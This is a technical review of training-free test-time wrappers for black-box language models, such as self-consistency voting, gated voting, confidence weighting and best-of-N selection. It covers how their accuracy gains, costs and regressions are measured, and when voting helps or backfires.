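# Training-free test-time wrappers for black-box language models: accuracy gains, costs and failures

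## What a test-time wrapper is and how its gain is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Most people who build on such a model never see the weights. They send text to a server through an application programming interface (API), get text back, and pay for both. Researchers call a model used this way a black box. A call is one query to the model and its reply.

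A test-time wrapper is a procedure that makes extra calls to a fixed model and combines the replies into one answer. "Test time" means when the model is used, after training. The simplest wrapper asks the same question several times and returns the most frequent answer. This method is usually called self-consistency, a slightly misleading name because it is unrelated to logical consistency, which means that a model's answers to related questions fit the logical relations between those questions.

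Most wrappers belong to one of five kinds, and some mix them. The call counts below are for the configurations that Mirzaei (2026) ran on small open models in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. That paper did not include the last kind. A verifier judges a candidate answer and can be the same model, another model, a program or a solver.

| Kind | What the extra calls do | Where the final answer comes from | Calls per question |
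| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | Answer the same question again | The most frequent answer | Up to 16 |
| Select | Produce candidates, then judge them | The candidate the verifier prefers | 9 (eight candidates, one judgement) |
| Revise | Criticise and rewrite an earlier answer | The last version | 7 (three rounds) |
| Debate | Let several copies read each other's answers and reply | A vote over the last answers | 9 (three copies) |
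| Enforce constraints | Ask related questions that logic ties together | The answers that obey the rules and best fit the replies | Grows with the number of related questions |

### Borderline cases

Rewording a prompt does not make a wrapper. An instruction to think step by step changes the model's output, and often lengthens it, but the model is still called only once, so there are no other outputs to combine. The same is true of a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both belong to the baseline, and a fair test gives the wrapper and the baseline the same prompt and the same mode.

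Methods that use a separately trained helper are harder to classify. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters to look at an image and a question and write a short hint. The large target model then receives the hint followed by the question, and answers in a single call. The target model stays fixed, and its owner doesn't need to cooperate. But training the hint-writer took about $260 of API calls, 11 hours of GPU time and thousands of questions with known answers. The method is therefore not training-free, and some of its gain presumably comes from those known answers.

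In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe their method as training-free and suitable for black-box models. The model answers a question once, rewrites the question in several ways, answers the rewrites, and then compares a good attempt with a bad one to write rules for later questions. This is a wrapper with two unusual features. It chooses which attempts to compare by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model, which requires token probabilities that many interfaces don't provide. It also keeps its rules from one question to the next, so an answer can depend on earlier questions.

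A method that runs code or a solver is still a wrapper if it makes extra model calls. For example, it can ask the model for eight programs, execute them on an ordinary computer and count the outputs. A method that makes only one call and then repairs the reply with a program is post-processing, which can outperform a wrapper. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, had GPT-5.2 list the relations between entities in a document, under rules such as "if a is the spouse of b, then b is the spouse of a". One system showed the model its rule violations and asked for a revision, for up to three rounds. Another took the first reply and used a program to add every fact the rules implied. On the DWIE collection, the program scored 0.710 and the revision loop 0.692, where 1 is perfect, and the program cost 3.6 times less.

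### What an interface exposes or withholds

The settings an interface offers limit which wrappers can run. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word); at 0, it picks the most probable one. Sun found that the GPT-5.2 endpoint rejected any temperature set by the user. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports that Claude models from Opus 4.7 on do not accept temperature 0, and *AI4Fire* (2026) reports that the GPT-6 Astra endpoint fixes the temperature at 1. Voting still works under these limits because it needs replies that vary, but researchers can't run a repeatable baseline at temperature 0.

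Settings that control reasoning are even less reliable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 returned no reasoning tokens when reasoning was requested. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 uses its default reasoning level, without returning an error, when given only an outdated setting for its reasoning budget.

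So a study that reports "reasoning off" is describing the setting it requested, and the model may still have reasoned. *ViAdminShift* checks the replies, counting one as reasoned if the API returns reasoning text or if the billed output exceeds the visible text by more than 40 tokens. With reasoning set as low as the interface allowed, 3,056 of 3,057 replies from Claude Opus 5.5 in one experiment still counted as reasoned. This check can still miss reasoning, because a reported count of zero reasoning tokens does not show that the model skipped it. *AI4Fire* gives the same caution about its own Claude figures.

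Token probabilities matter to any wrapper that weighs answers by confidence, but some interfaces don't return them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), the provider returned the five most probable tokens at each position. These are usually enough to compare the chosen option in a multiple-choice question with its best rival, but in 261 of 12,672 samples they gave only a lower bound on the gap. A cap on output length can also leave a voting wrapper with no answers to count. In the same work, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B used all its tokens on reasoning at caps of 2,048 and 4,096 and never reached an answer.

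Some users reach models through resellers, which adds further uncertainty to measurements. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers in *What the Middleman Delivers* and flagged nine for answers that differed measurably from the official model's. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, so a wrapper's cost measured through such a service may reflect the reseller rather than the wrapper.

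### Rescues and regressions

Put a wrapper and its baseline on the same N questions. An override is a case in which the wrapper replaces the baseline answer with a different one. If the override turns a wrong answer into a right one it is a rescue; if it turns a right answer into a wrong one it is a regression. The terms follow Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, who used them for changes to a voted answer. An override that swaps one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy where it was. With R rescues and D regressions, then,

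change in accuracy = (R − D) / N.

For any wrapper on any test, the net gain is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. Separating the two counts is useful because a single accuracy figure hides both. Suppose the baseline gets 150 of 200 questions right. Wrapper A corrects 12 of the 50 wrong answers and makes 2 of the right ones wrong, while wrapper B corrects 34 and makes 24 wrong. Each gains 10 questions, so a results table would show the same increase for both, from 75% to 80%.

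B makes 16% of the originally correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for A. Someone whose users rely on the existing answers would want A. Someone planning to develop a rule for when to trust the wrapper might prefer B, because a perfect rule would gain 17 points with B and 6 with A.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Ma and Zhang reported two settings of one rule: one gained 2.15 points with 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, and the other gained 2.59 points with no regressions.

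### Headroom

Headroom is the share of questions the baseline still gets wrong, and no wrapper can gain more than that. It also changes how much a regression matters. Hou and colleagues write the identity in rates. Let B be the baseline accuracy, r the fraction of wrong answers that the method repairs and h the fraction of right answers that it harms. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − B) × r − B × h.

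The gain is positive only if r/h exceeds B/(1 − B). The method must therefore repair at more than three times the rate at which it harms when the baseline is 75%, and at more than nine times that rate when the baseline is 90%.

The paper's own results show a smaller gain for the model that started with higher accuracy. On a test of 1,145 questions about images, Claude 4.5 Haiku started at 78.25%. The hints repaired 49.4% of its errors and harmed 6.0% of its right answers, for a gain of 6.0 points. The larger Claude 4.5 Opus started at 91.0%. The hints repaired 37.9% of its errors and harmed 3.1% of its right answers, for a gain of 0.6 points. Opus's harm rate was about half of Haiku's, but its gain was only a tenth as large, mostly because it had so few errors to repair.

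A gain can be reported in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. Zheng and colleagues do the latter on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.9% to 83.1% and that of a 70-billion-parameter one from 90.1% to 95.1%. The larger model gained 5.0 points and the smaller one 13.2, but the method removed a slightly larger share of the larger model's errors, 50% against 44%. Points better measure the benefit to a user, while the error share is probably a better guide to whether the mechanism still works on a stronger model. Both measures are inflated here because they compare a method that makes many model calls with a plain single-pass answer.

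### The matched budget

Comparing any wrapper with a single call overstates how much the wrapper's method helps, because a wrapper makes the model write more, and writing more usually raises accuracy whatever the text is for. Mirzaei reports results on GSM8K for Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Self-Refine scored 72.0%, which was 1.9 points above one call with some randomness (70.1%) but the same as one call at temperature 0. Voting over repeated samples, using the same number of tokens as Self-Refine, scored 78.3%, or 6.3 points higher.

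A matched budget means that both methods use the same number of calls or tokens. Mirzaei's procedure sets the budget by what each method actually uses. The model first writes 16 independent solutions to every question. The experimenter draws subsets of every size from 1 to 16 from that pool and votes within each, which gives a curve of voting accuracy against tokens. The experimenter then counts the tokens a wrapper used, including its critiques and discarded drafts, and reads voting's accuracy at that count off the curve. The wrapper is worth the tokens it uses only if it is more accurate than voting at the same count.

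Refinements of voting can also seem to improve accuracy when they are compared only with a single sample. Bahuguna tested a rule that looks at eight samples, keeps their most frequent answer if enough of them agree, and otherwise votes over 64. On 198 graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% with one sample, 36.8% under the rule, and 36.9% with plain voting over 64 samples. The rule used about 40 samples per question instead of 64, but it was no more accurate than plain voting.

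Any unit for the budget favours some wrappers over others. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives every method eight passes through the model, but on identical hardware, choosing among eight parallel samples took 36 minutes and eight successive rounds of self-revision took 101, since each round must wait for the one before. Counting only generated tokens favours wrappers that reread their own output. When Mirzaei also counted input tokens, the gap between selecting the best of eight samples and voting, which was ahead, grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points in the GSM8K setting above, because the judging call reads eight full solutions.

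Counting calls alone misses the cost of hidden reasoning, which the user cannot see but pays for as output on every call a wrapper makes. In *DATUM* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, turning on hidden reasoning raised the API bill by 23% to 101% and the score by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1, with no change in the number of calls.

### The paired comparison

Since both methods answer the same questions, the right test compares them question by question. Score each question +1 for a rescue, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain, and its standard error is

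√(R + D − (R − D)²/N) / N.

The sum R + D is under the square root, so every changed answer adds noise even when the changes cancel. In the invented example, wrapper A's standard error is 1.8 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.6. Wrapper B's standard error is 3.8 points, and its interval runs from −2.4 to 12.4. Only A's gain is distinguishable from zero, although both wrappers have the same gain on the same test. Treating the baseline and the wrapper as if they had answered separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 4.2 points for both, and A's gain would no longer be distinguishable from zero either.

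Published work mostly computes such intervals by resampling. Mirzaei redraws the questions 10,000 times with replacement to see how the gain varies. Sun uses a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs at random within each document and measures how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. With 150 questions, Mirzaei's design could reliably detect differences of about five or six points, larger than many reported gains. When many methods are tested, some also show a difference by chance. Of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, 15 had intervals that excluded zero, and 10 remained significant after a correction for the number of methods tested in each setting. Self-Refine's deficit of 6.3 points was among those that were no longer significant.

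A model's answers also vary from run to run, which resampling questions does not measure. Hou and colleagues measured this variation by asking the unaided models every question a second time. The second pass "repaired" 6% to 16% of the first pass's errors and "harmed" 2% to 3% of its right answers. At those rates, rerunning the baseline in the 200-question example would produce three to eight rescues and three to five regressions.

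## Voting over repeated answers from one model

Self-consistency prompts the model to write out its working before it answers, a technique known as chain of thought. The wrapper sends this prompt many times at a temperature above 0, so the working differs between replies. A short program then extracts the final answer from each reply and returns the plurality answer, which is the one that occurs most often, even if it doesn't have a majority.

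Voting needs no token probabilities, verifier or second model, so it runs on almost any interface. But a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, as it can with numbers or option letters. Voting can't be applied directly to essays, since two essays rarely match.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 replies per question and compared the vote with a single chain-of-thought reply at temperature 0. The table gives the percent accuracy of both methods on GSM8K, where the answer is a number, and on StrategyQA, where it is yes or no.

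| Model | GSM8K, one reply | GSM8K, 40 votes | StrategyQA, one reply | StrategyQA, 40 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

A gain of 17.9 points without any training was remarkable in 2022, but it compares 40 calls with one, and the best of these models got four in ten grade-school problems wrong with one call, so there was a lot of room to improve. The gains on StrategyQA were smaller. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with both one reply and 40, because voting can't select an answer that the model never gives.

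### What many votes converge on

Average accuracy on a benchmark often improves monotonically with the number of votes, with diminishing returns after about 40, but this pattern does not hold for many individual questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common view that it holds for accuracy in general.

If a model's replies to a question are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as votes accumulate, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) state as a proposition in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that the probability of the vote being wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of votes if the right answer is the single most likely one, and approaches one otherwise. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share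 of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

Voting favors the right answer to a question when the plurality margin is positive. This margin is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong answer, so it can be positive even if the model is right less than half the time. For example, suppose a model gets each of two questions right 40% of the time. On question A, six wrong answers have a probability of 10% each, so the margin is +30 points. On question B, one wrong answer has a probability of 50% and another has 10%, so the margin is −10 points.

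With three votes, the right answer wins outright if it gets at least two of them. That has the same probability on both questions:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352.

The correct answer can also win a three-way tie, in which it and two different wrong answers get one vote each. If the wrapper breaks ties at random, the correct answer wins a third of them. On question A, such ties occur with probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² × 5/6 = 0.36, which adds 12 percentage points to the correct answer's chance of winning and brings it to 47.2%. On question B, they occur with probability 3 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.12, which adds 4 points and brings it to 39.2%.

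| Votes | Question A: errors spread over six answers | Question B: one wrong answer at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| 40 | about 99% | about 25% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

The two questions have the same single-reply accuracy, but voting accuracy approaches its limit at a different speed on each. When the two most likely answers have probabilities p and q, and there are already many votes, each further vote multiplies the chance that the less likely answer wins by about 1 − (√p − √q)². That factor is 0.90 on question A and 0.994 on question B, so harm from voting can barely show in a test with three or five votes.

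Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the prediction on 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and five benchmarks, with up to 30 votes. They estimated each model's answer distribution for every question and used it to predict the accuracy of the vote. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and number of votes, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.48 points on average.

Voting itself achieved little in that test. On GSM8K, at least one of 30 replies was right on 54.4% of questions, compared with 34.3% for a single reply, yet going from 2 votes to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The authors explain this with a bound. Let p be the average accuracy of one reply and ρ the correlation between the correctness of two replies to the same question. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, ρ is 1, and if every question is equally hard for it, ρ is 0. With two possible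 outcomes, voting can change accuracy by at most

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

At the average measured ρ of 0.78, a model that is right half the time could gain at most 11 points. On average, the models achieved only 11% to 21% of the gain the bound allowed.

Most of these models had to state the answer before giving any reasons, which limits how much the replies can differ. The two that reasoned first regardless of the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes, while the others changed by −1.0 to +1.0 points. Raising the temperature did not have the same benefit as reasoning first. For one Qwen model, the 30 replies included the right answer more often at a higher temperature, but most of the added variety was in wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

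Voting over many replies can raise accuracy when the model is already strong and works through problems. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, drew at least 80 replies per problem from each of 11 open models on hard mathematics and science questions. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B reached 85.4% with five votes and an estimated 90.0% in the limit of infinitely many. Their convergence theorem, like the proposition above, guarantees only that enough votes find the model's most frequent answer, and whether that answer is correct depends on the model.

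### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna measured how often questions like B occur in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Bahuguna drew 64 replies to each question from two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and estimated the expected accuracy of one reply and of a 64-vote plurality. Voting backfires on a question if the vote is less accurate than one reply.

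| Model | Questions that backfire | One reply | 64 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

So voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average. This is possible because voting can gain more on a question than it can lose. It can lose less than 50 points, because a right answer that isn't the most likely one has a probability below 50%. With four options, it can gain almost 75 points, because the right answer can be the most likely one with a probability barely above 25%. Bahuguna found extremes close to these limits. The worst losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points respectively.

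The backfire rate makes voting look more harmful than it is, because it counts a drop in accuracy from 5% to 0 on a question the same as a drop from 45% to 0. The rate is also close to what low accuracy alone implies. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and almost any question with a wrong vote counts as a backfire unless the right answer never appeared. A model whose vote was right on 90% of the questions could have a backfire rate of at most about 10%.

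The average gain is also somewhat doubtful. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and kept 151 to test them. On the 151, Qwen scored 31.82% with one reply and 31.79% with 64 votes, so its whole average gain came from the 47, which happened to be easier. Llama improved on the 151, from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its single-reply accuracy there was almost exactly what guessing would give.

### Gates that decide when to vote

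If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a gate could decide when to use it. Bahuguna calculated the accuracy of a perfect gate by using the right answers to pick the best number of votes for each question. It reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. After correcting for the use of the same replies to pick the number of votes and to score the result, the realistic ceiling is perhaps 10 to 14 points above a single reply.

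Neither of the two gates that Bahuguna built came close to it. The agreement gate, described earlier, goes on to 64 votes only if the first few replies disagree too much. None of the 22 settings tried beat plain voting by a meaningful margin, probably because of the gate's design. Both branches return the most common answer, one from a small vote and one from a large vote, and both votes tend to favour the same most likely answer. When that answer is wrong, the gate can change the number of votes but is unlikely to correct the answer.

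Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness on these questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's replies agreed, the plurality answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% it scored on questions where its replies agreed least. Bahuguna does not explain this and lists it as an open problem.

The entropy gate failed for a simpler reason. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a low value suggests confidence. The gate averaged entropy over four whole replies, accepted their most common answer if the average was low, and otherwise took 64 votes. But only one of a reply's roughly 600 tokens was the answer, so the average measured how predictable the prose was. The gate scored 31.8% for Qwen on the 151 test questions, the same as one reply or 64 votes, even though Bahuguna had tuned its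 threshold on those questions.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports more success with small Qwen and Gemma models, where gates that skip voting on many questions beat voting on all of them. The best gates skipped 59% to 100% of the questions for Qwen and 10% to 58% for Gemma. Two differences make this less contradictory than it seems. When these gates skip the vote, they keep the model's original answer, so they can avoid regressions, in which voting replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A gate that always returns some plurality cannot do this. Also, the better gate was a statistical model that combined a confidence margin with prompt length and entropy. Fitting it presumably required questions with known answers, so it is not strictly training-free. The paper also provides a useful check for any wrapper. A perfect gate improves accuracy over always applying the wrapper by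 exactly the regression rate, so a gate can add little when regressions are rare.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a larger audit of how far agreement can be trusted in general. It uses 265,000 replies to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, which 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 replies per question. Votes with more agreement were correct more often in all twelve conditions, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect relation.

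GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the least useful in this respect. On GPQA, at least 80% of its replies agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Replies from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate, at 52% compared with 48% for GPT-4.1.

Some of this agreement was about an option's position more than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer had the same content across the orderings on only 35% of them. Both models also avoided option D whatever it contained. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make confident errors look more common than they are. But different participants using different prompts often got the same wrong answer, so sampling noise can't explain all of these errors.

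### Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike

Bahuguna could not afford to test whether voting backfires less on models with a reasoning mode. Comparing two different models would not have isolated the effect of reasoning anyway, since they also differ in training data, size and much else. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided both problems by using Qwen3, an open model that can answer with its reasoning mode on or off using the same weights. The study tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 questions from five benchmarks. It collected eight replies to each question from each setup, 74,944 in total.

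Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong replies to the same question give the same wrong answer. If n replies are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For six wrong replies that split four to two, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. C is 1 if all six agree and 0 if all six differ. A high C is bad for voting because wrong votes concentrated on one answer can outnumber the correct votes, as on question B.

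The table shows the effect of turning reasoning on. "Mostly wrong" is the share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
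| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. This may be because a model with reasoning on gets fewer questions wrong, and perhaps those that remain are questions with one very tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong replies. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough questions to compare. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, and the ten comparisons come from only two sets of weights, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single number.

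On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, eight votes captured about the same share of headroom, the accuracy left to gain, for the four models that reasoned (25.0%) as for the four that did not (24.9%). Voting therefore did not show the drop in usefulness that would be expected when errors are more alike. The reasoning models gained fewer points on average, 1.1 compared with 3.5, but they had far less left to gain. Qwen3's shares were also similar with reasoning on and off, at 31% and 32% for the smaller version and 29% and 30% for the larger.

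The two effects roughly cancel. Reasoning concentrates the errors, which makes a right answer in the minority less likely to win the vote. When one to three of eight replies were right, voting with the smaller Qwen3 chose the right answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off, although there were too few such questions for a firm conclusion. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions with mostly wrong replies, from 36.9% to 13.6% averaged over the ten comparisons. On the other questions, most replies are right, so the occasional wrong one loses the vote however similar the errors are. Voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of those questions.

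The balance was not exact on the other four benchmarks, where voting captured 16.3% of the headroom for reasoning models and 9.1% for the other models.

These results also fit those of Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose reasoning models gained more from voting than their other models, which committed to an answer before doing any work. Qwen3 with reasoning off still wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH-500, enough for its attempts to diverge. Voting seems to help only if the model writes out enough working for its replies to differ, but a long reasoning phase already removes many of the errors that voting would have removed.

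Althoubi's figures suggest that where a reasoning mode is available, turning it on is a better first use of tokens than voting, though the paper does not make this comparison. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 89.4% with eight votes and reasoning off, using about 9,600 tokens per problem. With reasoning on, a single reply scored 94.8% using about 5,250 tokens. The larger model scored 89.8% with voting, using about 7,000 tokens, and 95.8% with reasoning, using about 4,400.

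Althoubi's and Bahuguna's studies both used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. All of Bahuguna's questions are multiple choice, as are two of Althoubi's five benchmarks. That format makes voting more likely to backfire, because wrong answers are split among only three options and because writers of hard exams choose wrong options that look right. Althoubi used only eight replies per question, so the 2.7-fold reduction might be larger or smaller with more.

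### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every reply equally, whatever its probability. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried weighting each reply by its probability, as a sign of confidence. On GSM8K with PaLM, the weighted vote reached 74.1% accuracy when the probabilities were adjusted for length, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The adjusted probabilities were nearly equal across replies, so the weights hardly mattered. Without the length adjustment, the weighted vote's accuracy fell to 59.9%.

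Althoubi's much broader test weighted votes by six kinds of signal, including token probabilities, reply length and the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and by a fitted combination of all six. Testing these seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks gave 280 combinations. None significantly beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

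One problem is that a signal can rank questions well without ranking the replies to a single question. Bahuguna measured how strongly the model preferred its chosen option letter when writing it. Over the whole benchmark, this margin was large for 82% of right replies and 76% of wrong ones, a small but real difference. Within a single question, the difference between right and wrong replies was indistinguishable from zero. Even in replies that disagreed with the plurality, the model typically favored its chosen letter by odds of more than 700 million to one. The model's earlier working has apparently determined the answer by the time it writes the letter, and the letter's probability reflects almost none of the doubt.

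A signal can also change meaning between settings. In Althoubi's fitted combination, a high probability on the answer counted in favour of a reply from the smaller Qwen3 when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. A weighting rule copied from one model to another could therefore favour the wrong replies.

These tests cover weights and not every use of confidence. A method that discards low-confidence replies before the vote falls outside the 280 combinations.

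### Measurements on frontier models

Evidence on the strongest commercial models is thinner, and some of it is unreliable. By the end of 2025, there were signs that commercial models gain less from voting. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested voting on mathematical questions about images in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*. Voting added 8.5 to 10.4 points over one chain-of-thought reply for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini gained 2.4 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost half a point. Higher starting accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because the best open model started above GPT-4o mini, at 69.7% against 65.9%, and still gained 10 points.

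Voting often adds little to stronger models because their single answers leave little room for improvement. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. With a single reply, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6% and Claude Opus 4 97.9%. Voting could have added at most 1.2 points for GPT-5 and 2.1 for Claude, and Ku found that sampling several replies had no meaningful effect.

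Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but voting has gained little on them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) applied voting to agents, meaning models that carry out a task over several steps. A vote over three complete runs raised GPT-5 from 79.6% to 80.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 72.2% to 72.3%. Three votes are few, and as question B shows, a larger vote could help or hurt much more. But the study found that 61% of the tested Claude model's errors were consistent, compared with 25% for a Llama model, and that Llama benefited most from voting, as error concentration predicts.

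Bahuguna cites similar results from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, and 60% of their errors came with at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question. Rewording a question differs from repeating it, but the errors were just as stable.

In a small test, Ding asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. For 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies gave the same answer, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate overall, and only 20% of its answers with that level of agreement were wrong. The absolute numbers need caution because Opus scored 58% by vote, below the 69.5% that Althoubi measured for the far smaller Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. Something in the set-up or the choice of questions probably lowered Opus's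 score. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often gave the same wrong answers, which matters for votes between different models.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports much larger effects. Five votes raised GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90% on 100 GSM8K problems and lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 74.3%. Neither result is strong evidence. The single-reply scores of 78% look low, since GPT-3 reached the same score with voting in 2022 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 98% on the same problems. The study capped replies at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when it found no clearly marked answer, so voting may have corrected for cut-off or misread replies rather than mistakes in reasoning. The 74.3% score also cannot be a share of 100 problems, so it must be based on a different number of problems.

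Agreement has been more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, GPT-5 was right on 88.1% of the tasks on which all three runs agreed, compared with 79.6% of all tasks, but it answered only 55% of the tasks. Requiring five matching runs raised accuracy to 90.2% and cut the share answered to 48%. With the same filter, Gemini 3 Pro answered 65% of the tasks and was right on 73.4% of those, only about one point above its usual accuracy.

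## Choosing among candidate answers

A vote can reject a correct answer that the model has already produced, and repeating the run rarely helps. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models that plan sequences of tool calls. On 25 tasks, the vote chose a wrong plan even though Qwen3.5-9B had also produced a correct one. An independent run chose the same wrong plan on 24 of those tasks.

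A selection wrapper judges the candidates instead of counting them. In its usual form, best-of-N, the model answers a question N times, a verifier assesses the candidates, and the wrapper returns the one the verifier prefers. This works only if a right answer is among the candidates and the verifier picks it:

accuracy = P(a right answer is present) × P(the wrapper picks it when it is present).

More samples make a right answer more likely to be present, but they also give the verifier more wrong answers to reject.

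### Candidate availability

Candidate availability is how often the right answer appears anywhere among the sampled answers. The literature calls it coverage or pass@k, where k is the number of samples. To estimate it for one question, researchers sample N answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the N include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

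Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, this share rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried selecting answers by voting and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

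Selection looked much better where a program could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, from which each project's tests selected the fix. But the same tests also graded the fix, so a faulty fix that passed them counted as correct.

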